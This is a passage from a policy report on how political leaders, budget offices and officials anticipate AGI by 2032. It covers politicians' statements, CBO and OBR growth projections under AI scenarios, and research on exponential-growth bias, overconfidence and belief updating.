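The scientists' complaint about evidence holds despite this result, because a leader can repeat a company's forecast without checking it and still turn out to be right. Checking matters more when a forecast is used to justify decisions that are hard to reverse. A more flexible budget would be useful even if AI progress stopped, but *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) points to commitments that would be harder to undo. In its plan for AI, the European Commission says the next generation of models should bring a leap towards AGI, and the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

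### What Biden's AI adviser expected

Ben Buchanan, the special adviser on AI in Joe Biden's White House, discussed AGI with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025, about six weeks after leaving office. The interview was headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan did not love the term AGI, but he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.

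These measures are weak evidence of what the White House believed about AGI. The chip restrictions began in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and a government could want them simply to keep a military advantage. The reporting rule let the government find out what new models could do, which is useful whether AGI is near or far off.

The interview also shows how easily the subject of a forecast can change during a conversation. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) lists the definitions that Klein and Buchanan used. They began with AI that does basically anything a person can do at a computer, but better. Later they lowered the standard to systems that exceed human abilities in some cases, which chess programs have done for decades. They seemed to settle on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, objects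 that this would cover calculators. That is a little unfair, since calculators replaced people at only one narrow task, but the definitions differ enough to make Buchanan's forecast hard to score. Before acting on it, a government would need to know which jobs he meant and how many.

### What officials may be holding back

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's decline, compares European AI policy today to the early days of Covid, when the trend was clear but too uncomfortable to say out loud. It says many European policymakers share its view that AI calls for the most ambitious political programme since the war, "even if they cannot voice it in public".

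The authors offer no names, numbers or interviews in support. Campaigners also tend to meet sympathetic officials, and a polite official may seem to agree more than he does. The authors' account of their own behaviour is better evidence. They admit that at meetings in Brussels, Paris and Berlin they said only that AI was important and urgent, although their real beliefs went much further. If people whose job is to give such warnings soften them in front of officials, it is plausible that officials do the same in front of voters and colleagues.

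In several other cases, people have said different things to different audiences. Representative Seth Magaziner told Mathur that around 2023 Nancy Pelosi, the outgoing Speaker of the House, had described AI to him as the most important issue Congress would face. In April 2026, members of the House held a roundtable that was described as quiet in a headline on Rep. Min's website. One question put to the experts was whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Because these remarks later became public, they aren't evidence of beliefs that stay private, but they do suggest that politicians speak more freely when they expect a smaller audience.

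Mathur also saw politicians adjust their positions when she emailed every member of Congress to ask whether she had classified them correctly. Democrats' press staff soon sent anxious messages explaining that "critical" was too simple, and she moved about a dozen Democrats out of that category. One was Dave Min, who had told a roundtable earlier in the year that he feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI. After her email, he sent a statement that praised AI's innovation before mentioning its risks. Both statements may be sincere, but a count based on the first would have classified him differently from one based on the second.

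Politicians have good reasons to be careful about dates. Von der Leyen's one sentence brought her a public letter, a request for documents and a complaint to the Ombudsman, while leaders who said "soon" have avoided most of this. A minister who names a year will also be asked what the government is doing to be ready by then. Money may matter too. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the AI industry was spending a tremendous amount on the 2026 elections, which affects members of Congress. Voters also have more immediate concerns. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 70% of respondents thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but a pollster told Roll Call in April that he had not seen candidates "running hard" on AI regulation and safety. He expected AI to affect the elections mainly through the price of energy.

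Leaders can also make stronger claims in public than they believe in private. A politician who wants faster building permits, a bigger research budget or tighter export controls gains from making advanced AI sound imminent. Speechwriters may add a dramatic forecast that the speaker has never thought much about.

Leaders' actions are a useful check on their statements. A LessWrong commenter who had recently started working in policy advised readers of the Congress analysis to compare each politician's statements with their votes, because any bill has flaws that can excuse a vote against it. Von der Leyen said in her speech that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, earlier than many forecasters did, but she proposed to respond with an EU budget that starts in 2028. If she had thought this would transform the economy, she would presumably have wanted something sooner. Negele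 and colleagues, who quote her speech as a sign that leaders now talk openly about such AI, put the plausible window for AGI between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and conclude that Europe lacks even the means to follow frontier AI closely.

Sanders's actions match his words more closely. He was on the January list, and in September he announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, which Axios says made him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill, drafted with Representative Greg Casar, would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sponsoring a bill is easier than passing one, but it commits him to a position that opponents can use against him.

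### Do officials trust AI companies too much?

*Europe 2031* describes officials who believe in rapid progress but keep quiet. Salvaggio sees the opposite problem in policymakers who accept the forecasts of companies whose funding depends on those forecasts. He argues that a leader with many hard problems and no quick solutions will be tempted by a product sold as the solution to all of them, and that officials may then put off difficult decisions. He gives the example of experts who are willing to use much more energy for AI now because they hope AGI will later work out how to deal with climate change.

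The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that under both Biden and Trump the US government had acted as "chief enabler" of American AI companies, using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to keep them ahead. The institute thinks the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm AI already does, and that warnings of extinction also help the companies by making AI seem more powerful than it is. It compares the present with the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative. Military ambitions and fear of Japanese competition drove that programme, which did not meet its own goals.

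Both rely on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio's title presents this as a finding that most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent. But the question covered only current approaches, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2032. The survey does show that officials who treated AGI by scaling alone as settled science were wrong about what researchers thought.

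The technical part of this criticism looks weaker now than when it was made. The AI Now Institute presented AI as able to reflect and remix what people had made but not to create anything. Since then AI has reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad and, by METR's estimate, helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Company forecasts have also moved earlier. When Salvaggio wrote, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. His current forecast works out to 2028 or 2029. An official who dismissed everything the companies said in early 2025 would have been less prepared for 2026 than one who believed about half of it.

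The criticism of officials' motives has held up better. Members of Congress still use the race with China to argue for coal and faster permits, neither of which would make AGI safer. Shrishak and Birhane found a speech in which a German minister, Karsten Wildberger, endorsed Nvidia's chief executive and declared, without giving evidence, that machines now surpass humans in intelligence. But the charge that officials are too credulous fits some much better than others. If only about one in 25 members of Congress has talked about AGI as a serious prospect, most of the legislature can't have been taken in by forecasts of it. The charge fits best when a leader announces large investments based on a company's promises.

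AI companies' claims about their technology now also help their opponents. When Sanders called for his ban, he said the heads of the major AI companies acknowledge that they are losing control of their technology. He took their account of its power seriously and concluded that the government should stop them from building it.

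## What official budgets and economic projections for 2032 assume about AI

Finance ministries have to make projections for 2032 whether or not their ministers talk about AGI. In the United States, the main projections come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that forecasts the budget for Congress. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. It puts unemployment in 2032 at 4.2%, which CBO considers normal when the economy is neither booming nor in recession. The share of adults who work or look for work falls from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036 because the make-up of the population changes. CBO therefore expects 2032 to be an ordinary year, although most of the surveyed security practitioners gave that year or an earlier one as their best guess for AGI.

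### A tenth of a percentage point

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) added an adjustment for AI to its productivity forecast for the first time in February 2026, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The adjustment applies to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage point to annual productivity growth in businesses outside farming over the coming decade. CBO has not published a figure for later years.

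CBO's February outlook (2026) projects that productivity will grow faster as more of the economy uses generative AI, while an ageing population holds back the supply of workers. The productivity projection covers businesses that produce about three-quarters of national output, so an extra 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth a year directly adds about 0.75% to output over ten years. Higher productivity also attracts investment, which adds a little more. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports that CBO expects output to be 1% higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI.

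If that gain builds up evenly, AI will have raised output by about 0.6% in 2032. For an economy of roughly $32 trillion growing at CBO's rate, that is a little over $200 billion at 2026 prices. This equals a third of one year's normal growth, so the American economy would be about four months ahead of where it would be without AI.

### Other official figures

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the forecasts behind the government's budgets, is also cautious about productivity. In November 2025 it expected trend productivity growth to rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030, as Harrison Moore reports in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. Even if AI caused the whole increase, it would add only 0.3 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. Under this forecast, AI could add more only if productivity growth from other sources slowed.

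The OBR's main forecast covers five years and stops short of 2032. In March 2026 the OBR expected the economy to grow by 1.6% a year in 2027 and 2028 and by 1.5% a year in 2029 and 2030, according to AJ Bell's *OBR lowers GDP outlook and sees CPI on target in 2026* (2026). If growth then stayed at 1.5%, output in 2032 would be about 10% higher than in 2026. The OBR published a newer *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) on 28 October.

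The Trump administration is much more optimistic than CBO. It expects growth of 3.0% a year, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) says AI is apparently a significant part of the administration's reasoning. The administration projects that this growth, together with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, will halve the deficit over ten years. The 3.0% figure doesn't show how much of the growth the administration attributes to AI.

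The EU's proposed budget for 2028–2034 is a spending plan, so growth matters less to it than how much money officials could move if AI changed their priorities. When von der Leyen spoke of AI approaching human reasoning, she was arguing for more of this flexibility. Without that flexibility, governments would have to decide in 2027 what to pay for in 2032.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

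*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed five groups about the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%. Governments and private companies typically forecast 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

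The researchers also asked economists about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 59% and unemployment to rise to 6% by 2030. The richest tenth of the population would own 75% of all wealth, up from 71%.

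The table shows what output would be in 2032 at these growth rates. In one row, growth rises in even steps from 1.8% in 2026 to 3.3% in 2030 and stays there, while in another it is 3.3% from the start.

| Growth from 2027 to 2032 | Output in 2032 compared with 2026 | Compared with CBO's 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| CBO: 1.8% a year | 11% higher | – |
| Median of each surveyed group: 2.5% | 16% higher | 4% higher |
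| Rapid AI: rising to 3.3% by 2030 | 19% higher | 7% higher |
| Trump administration: 3.0% | 19% higher | 7% higher |
| Rapid AI: 3.3% from 2027 | 22% higher | 9% higher |

Rapid AI progress would therefore add between $2.4 trillion and $3.3 trillion to CBO's figure for 2032, at 2026 prices, more than ten times what CBO attributes to AI. AI doesn't explain all of the difference between CBO's forecast and those of the surveyed groups, since CBO also expects low immigration to slow the economy. The administration's normal forecast is about as high as what economists forecast for a scenario they consider unlikely.

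Still, 3.3% is surprisingly low for a world in which machines are better than people at most tasks. The researchers found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it will exist. So even if CBO believed that AGI would arrive in 2032, its growth forecast might change much less than AI forecasters expect.

The economists have some historical support. Dynan and colleagues cite work by the economist Charles Jones, who showed that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, even as major new technologies arrived. Perhaps each technology only replaced the fading benefits of the last. But those technologies took over some human tasks and left people to do the rest. A machine that can do most human tasks might not follow the same pattern.

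### Why the central forecast stays near the trend

CBO says in its January 2026 forecast that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. An unlikely scenario barely moves the middle, even if its effects are large. For example, a 14% chance of 9% more output raises the average forecast by only about 1.3%.

CBO also sees a two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation at 2%, the upper limit corresponds to real growth of about 3%. If the remaining third is split evenly, CBO sees about a one-in-six chance of faster growth, close to the 14% chance the economists gave rapid AI. CBO's range allows for an AI boom, but people debating the budget mostly use the central figure.

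CBO also has to assume that current law stays in place. Gale and Auerbach (2026) explain that such projections are useful because they show where the budget is heading under existing laws. But this means CBO can't assume that Congress would respond to mass unemployment with new benefits, or tax AI companies to pay for them, even though Congress would probably do something similar. The forecast goes out of date quickly, too. The February outlook used economic data up to 3 December 2025, two months before the new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and 11 months before METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic.

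CBO also has to defend its central estimate to a Congress that would like to spend more. According to CSIS, an extra 0.1 point of productivity growth reduces deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. In the rapid scenario, economists expect productivity growth of 2% in 2030 instead of 1%. Simple scaling suggests that an extra full point throughout the decade would reduce deficits by about $3 trillion. If CBO included that in its baseline, legislators could commit the money years before AI had produced it.

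The productivity data so far are also a reason for caution. Output per hour in the United States has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, compared with 1.3% between 2013 and 2019, and some people credit AI. CSIS's alternative explanation is that companies kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021, then reduced their hours, which raised output per hour without any new technology. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive.

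*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also found that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most companies used AI lightly or not at all.

This is a good reason not to credit AI with the growth of the past few years, but it is much weaker evidence about 2032. The industry data used by CSIS end in 2024, before the improvement in programming agents that led forecasters to move their AGI dates earlier. CSIS also warns that a mistake about productivity could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over a decade, but that figure assumes the whole recent rise in productivity is temporary. CBO's adjustment for AI is worth only about $300 billion.

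A low growth forecast is a cautious basis for deciding how much to borrow, but the same forecast has unemployment at only 4.2%, so a government that relies on it may prepare for too few unemployed people.

### What an AI scenario could do for a finance ministry

Governments could keep a cautious central forecast and publish a separate scenario for transformative AI. CBO has partly done this. In 2025 it published eight alternatives to its long-term forecast, including one in which productivity grows half a percentage point faster and federal debt is 113% of GDP in 2055 instead of 156%. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) presents this faster growth as a possible effect of AI. The increase is five times what CBO now expects from AI, but half of what economists expect in the rapid scenario.

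CBO's 2026 exercise, *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, has four scenarios for the next ten years, none of which is an AI boom. All four make deficits larger, by between $166 billion and $379 billion out of total deficits of $24.4 trillion. An earlier CBO report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, describes how AI could affect the budget but says even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The OBR has published alternative scenarios alongside its central forecasts since 2010, according to its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), so it has the methods to produce one for AGI.

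Economists outside government have already done some of the calculations. The Budget Lab at Yale took the forecasts for rapid AI and assumed that productivity would grow by 2.5% a year for five years. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports what this would do to federal debt:

| Scenario | Debt in 2035, as a share of annual output |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118% |
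| AI surge with full employment | 100% |
| AI surge, fewer people working, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108% |
| AI surge, fewer people working, $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112% |

Job losses and generous support for displaced workers would together cancel two-thirds of the improvement. Support accounts for the smaller part, since raising it from $5,500 to $42,000 a year adds only 4 points to the debt. CBO's director is less hopeful about growth in general. He said in October 2026 that stabilising the debt through growth alone would take 5–6% a year, which he called "probably not plausible" (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Yale's best case needs much less growth. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, although Yale's stops in 2035 and pension and health care costs keep rising after that.

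Some of the projected improvement may also never happen. Dynan and colleagues calculated that half a percentage point of extra productivity growth would reduce debt after 30 years by 39% of annual output. Of those 39 points, 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Retired people's pensions rise only with prices, for example, and CBO assumes that budgets for defence and education lag behind too. In practice, Congress has kept most such spending roughly stable as a share of output for decades. If that continued, much of the gain would disappear. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, mentions that longer lives and an AI arms race could also add new costs.

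A finance ministry could use a scenario to find which parts of its budget depend on employment. American pensions are a good example because payroll taxes fund them, and AEI reports that the retirement trust fund will run out of reserves in 2032. CBO projects that nearly 60% of adults will have jobs in 2030. With the economists' figures for rapid AI, the share would be about 55.5%, which means roughly 7% fewer workers. Higher wages might make up for the lost payroll tax, but not if the gains from AI all went to owners of capital, as Dynan and colleagues assume in their most extreme scenario, in which AI raises productivity growth by a full percentage point.

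The ministry could also prepare its response in advance. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small programmes that governments could expand later, such as help for displaced workers or a public fund that buys company shares. Congress could pass triggers now that would automatically start the help if unemployment stays above a set level, or the share purchases if capital's share of income stays above a set level. Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the American debate about competition from China came only after the damage to workers and towns had become entrenched. A trigger based on unemployment would still respond late, since people have to lose their jobs first, but the help could start without a new law.

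Douglas Elmendorf, one of the paper's authors, ran CBO from 2009 to 2015. In July 2026 he told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI could affect taxes and spending.

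## What experiments and voting data say about why leaders misjudge the near future

Elmendorf's remark about Congress resembles the surveyed practitioners' complaint that their colleagues think they have time. Officials may have more urgent work, but psychologists and political scientists have also measured several habits of judgement that would make people slow to prepare for something that grows quickly and arrives on an uncertain date. They studied students, online volunteers, military officers, aid officials, sitting politicians and voters. None of the studies concerned AI timelines, so they can only suggest explanations.

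### Extending a curve by eye

Suppose a quantity doubles from 1 to 2 in six months. Someone who notices the doubling will expect it to reach 4 after another six months, while someone who notices only that it rose by 1 will expect it to reach 3.

| Years from now | If it doubles every six months | If it adds 1 every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 6 |
| 3 | 128 | 8 |
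| 4 | 512 | 10 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 12 |

After one year, the two forecasts are still close enough that an official might blame the difference on a bad measurement. The doubling quantity makes three-quarters of its total gain in the fifth year.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it keeps doubling. Wagenaar and Sagaria published the classic experiments in 1975, in which people extended a growing series of numbers, or a curve on a graph, by intuition. Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restated the result as a formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

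α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the true exponent that they take into account. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The other term, α, was usually 1 or slightly more, but it varied enough to make some people's guesses much higher than others'.

Timmers and Wagenaar describe an index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. A person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would multiply by only about 1.2 each year and predict about 400. From a graph, the same person would predict about 180. For the doubling quantity in the table, the formula gives 8 after five years, which is even lower than the 12 from adding 1 each time.

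Seeing a longer series of data doesn't seem to help people extrapolate exponential growth, according to a follow-up experiment, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

Inverting a growing series so that it shrinks does help people predict it. Timmers and Wagenaar asked 35 students in Utrecht to extend shrinking series, which showed population growth as a fall in the land available per person. Among those who predicted the value for 1980, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter predicted about as well as is mathematically possible. Most of the change in a shrinking series has already happened in the visible part, and the answer can't fall below zero. An adviser could try this with AI by showing a minister the falling price of a fixed piece of work instead of the rising ability of the models.

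Wording matters too. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people to imagine an epidemic. They told some people the daily percentage growth in cases and others how many days cases took to double. Each group had between 102 and 116 respondents per question. The correct answers are based on 974 cases growing for 30 days.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given a daily rate | Median answer, given a doubling time |
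|---|---|---|---|
| Cases if they grow 9% a day, or double every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases if they grow 26% a day, or double every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the faster growth to the slower | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Giving people doubling times reduced the share who got the fast-growth question badly wrong from 90% to 67%. The share fell only from 94% to 87% on the last question, which matters most for policy because it is about what a government would gain by slowing the growth.

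People also underestimate the benefit of slowing growth, and their low forecasts only partly explain this. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compared people's estimates of avoided cases with the difference between their own two forecasts. Among people who answered the question about avoided cases first, 66% of those given rates and 76% of those given doubling times gave an estimate lower than their own forecasts implied. An official might therefore accept a forecast of fast growth and still underestimate the benefit of a measure that slows it.

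The scale of a chart can add to the problem. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves during the Covid-19 pandemic, when exponential growth was widely covered in the news. They still greatly underestimated the growth, especially when the chart had an ordinary scale and the epidemic was well advanced. They did better with a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

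However, Schonger and Sele point out that most things that grow exponentially eventually reach a limit, so a curve that flattens may be a better long-run model. If the quantity in the first table doubled for another 18 months and then stopped, it would end at 16. The person who predicted 12 would have been nearly right, and the person who predicted 2,048 would have been wrong by a factor of 128. The experiments used series designed to grow exponentially, but an official looking at AI benchmarks also has to judge whether the growth will last.

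### Teaching people to double

The best evidence that this bias affects political opinions comes from three online studies with American participants, run in the second half of March 2020, when known coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling every three days (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*).

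In the first study by Lammers and colleagues, people guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. On average, they underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they did not simply think the epidemic was small. One surveyed practitioner saw a similar pair of mistakes in leaders' views of AI.

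In the second study, half of the participants got a short reminder that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. The reminded group's guesses were closer to the real curve, and they supported social distancing more than the others did.

In the third study, all participants learnt the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then predicted the number 15 days later, when it would be 32 times as high. Half gave only the final figure, while the other half first guessed the number at each three-day step. The step-by-step group's guesses were 173% higher, or about 2.7 times as high. This group also supported distancing and lockdown measures more, and the statistical analysis suggested that their higher forecasts explained this.

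The article gives the statistical significance of the rise in support, but not its size, and P values of 0.019 and 0.024 are only moderately strong evidence. Using the method in briefings might therefore improve officials' arithmetic a lot but change their decisions only slightly. Earlier experiments had mostly found the bias hard to correct with instructions. Lammers and colleagues suspect that people were unusually ready to learn because the virus threatened them and their families, and AI may not yet feel as urgent to most ministers.

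*Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic* (Tranter and Vittert, 2020) surveyed people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States. Most understood exponential growth poorly, but those who understood it better were no more likely to keep their distance from others. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Lammers and colleagues. The survey compared the behaviour of different people, while the experiment changed what randomly chosen people knew and asked which policies they supported. The experiment is the better test of cause and effect, and support for a policy is closer to what an official decides. But the survey shows that people can understand exponential growth and still not act on it.

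### How sure officials are

Overconfidence would distort planning even for officials who read a curve correctly. Jeffrey Friedman, who teaches government at Dartmouth College, has tested military officers and civilian officials for it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 of them, from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were taking advanced courses at one of four institutions in Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. The test was part of the course, and in most classes more than 90% took part, so the sample doesn't depend on who was interested.

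Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

Friedman scored the officials by taking the difference between the stated probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0, and squaring it. A lower score is better. An official who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. When such statements are true only 57% of the time, the average is

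0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.35

Answering "50%" to everything would score 0.25, and picking numbers at random would average about 0.335. When these officials were 90% sure, they therefore scored slightly worse than they would have by picking at random.

All 19 classes were overconfident, and 96% of the participants would have scored better if they had been less certain every time. The pattern was similar for men and women, soldiers and civilians, and Americans and non-Americans. It also held when officials used phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers, and when they predicted events, such as a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the end of 2022.

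The practitioners may have been overconfident in the same way about AGI. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI would be 90% likely was 2040. If their 90% judgements were as unreliable as those in Friedman's test, the real chance of AGI by 2040 would be nearer 57%. The two tests differ too much for 57% to be a proper correction, but the possible overconfidence matters to a department that treats AGI by 2040 as nearly certain.

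Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes how Friedman tested this by reversing some questions. He asked half of one group for the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half for the chance of the opposite. Without bias, the two average answers would add up to about 100%, but the officials leaned towards "true" on both versions. A minister's estimate may therefore depend on whether an adviser asks for the chance that AGI will arrive by 2032 or the chance that it won't.

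In a two-minute training, Friedman showed some officials data on how overconfident people typically are. Their judgements became substantially less overconfident and more accurate. An official would still have to remember the lesson months later, when an AI forecast arrives, to benefit from it.

These findings concern quick intuitions, as Friedman acknowledges, and careful written analysis can instead be underconfident. He cites a study that found this in 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit. Another study found that 199 American intelligence judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. Analysts may therefore attach too many qualifications to a forecast, and a minister may later repeat it with most of them missing.

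### What new evidence does to a belief

An overconfident official could still do well by changing course when better evidence arrives. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how officials respond to new evidence at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants included government programme officers, ministry staff, aid agency staff and researchers. Only 162 of the 526 eligible people at the main workshops completed the survey, largely because the interviewers could work only during breaks. Vivalt and Coville also surveyed staff at the two banks' headquarters.

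Each participant read about a development programme and assigned probabilities to its possible effects. Participants then saw results from studies of the programme and assigned the probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied the size of the reported effect and the width of its uncertainty range.

This made it possible to compare each person's new belief with what the rules of probability require. The correct estimate is

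new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

and k depends on how uncertain the person and the study each are:

k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 percentage points, and a study finds 5. If the official's belief and the study are equally uncertain, k is one half and the new estimate should be 4. If the study has four times the variance of the belief, k is one fifth and the new estimate should be 3.4.

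The participants distinguished too little between precise and imprecise studies. They also changed their beliefs more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse by the same amount. Together, these errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified. The participants also became too sure of their new beliefs, with 95% confidence ranges that were 31% narrower than they should have been.

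Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to new evidence. The sample was small, so they could have missed a modest difference. The result still suggests that replacing officials with researchers would not remove the problem.

Officials who neglect uncertainty could treat all AI forecasts with a median of 2032 as the same advice, however wide their spread. The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI, because the same event can be good news for one ministry and bad news for another. A model that is better at programming might raise an economics minister's hopes for growth more than it raises a security minister's fears of cyberattacks. If so, the government would revise its view of AI's benefits faster than its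 view of the dangers.

Small changes in presentation improved people's reasoning. They gave more weight to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent range of uncertainty. They also responded more to the evidence when they saw more detail about the spread of results. An AI briefing could provide similar detail by giving the probability that advanced AI arrives in each period, along with the median forecast.

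Officials seem to want evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other local officials would pay to learn the results of studies and changed their beliefs in response. In another experiment, the researchers told mayors how well reminder letters to taxpayers work and gave them template letters to send. Officials who hear that AGI may arrive by 2032 rarely receive anything as easy to use.

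*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) found that sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to common reasoning errors as people who had never held office, even though strategy is part of a politician's job. The study used the kinds of decision tasks that psychologists use to find errors in ordinary people. In one task, politicians and citizens decided whether to extend a small loan programme, and the researchers varied the circumstances to see whether past spending swayed them. Such sunk costs can't be recovered, so they should not affect what to do next. A government swayed by them might keep paying for a ten-year AI project after the technology has made it pointless.

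### Voters and the disasters that don't happen

A politician with perfect judgement might still prepare too little, because preparation wins few votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with data on natural disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimate that $1 of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage. If they are right, a president who moved $100 million from relief to preparation would prevent about $1.5 billion of damage but lose the votes that the relief would have won.

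The same incentive could affect preparations for AI. Voters can see a government helping workers after they lose their jobs, or repairing a hospital's computers after an attack, but they can't see an attack that the government prevented by testing models early. The incentive to prepare is even weaker when a programme takes four years, because it may finish under another president, who can take the credit.

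Later research suggests that short-sightedness may be only part of the reason voters oppose spending on disaster preparation. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino of whether living through a natural disaster makes people more willing to pay for preparation. They found that people opposed the spending because they lacked information or had wrong ideas about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked experience of disasters. This is encouraging, because governments can provide information without waiting for a catastrophe. It also means that an AI disaster would not necessarily persuade voters to pay for preventing the next one.

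Politicians may also underestimate how much voters value preparation. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters care about both equally and that legislators could win support by funding preparation. Legislators typically believe that the public prefers relief.

This is compatible with Healy and Malhotra's findings, which are about how people voted. People may sincerely want a government to prepare and then forget about it on election day, because nothing went wrong. If voters don't care about preparation, a government needs ways to protect long-term programmes from elections, but if they care and don't notice it, politicians may only need to tell the public more about what they have done.

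### Britain in early 2020

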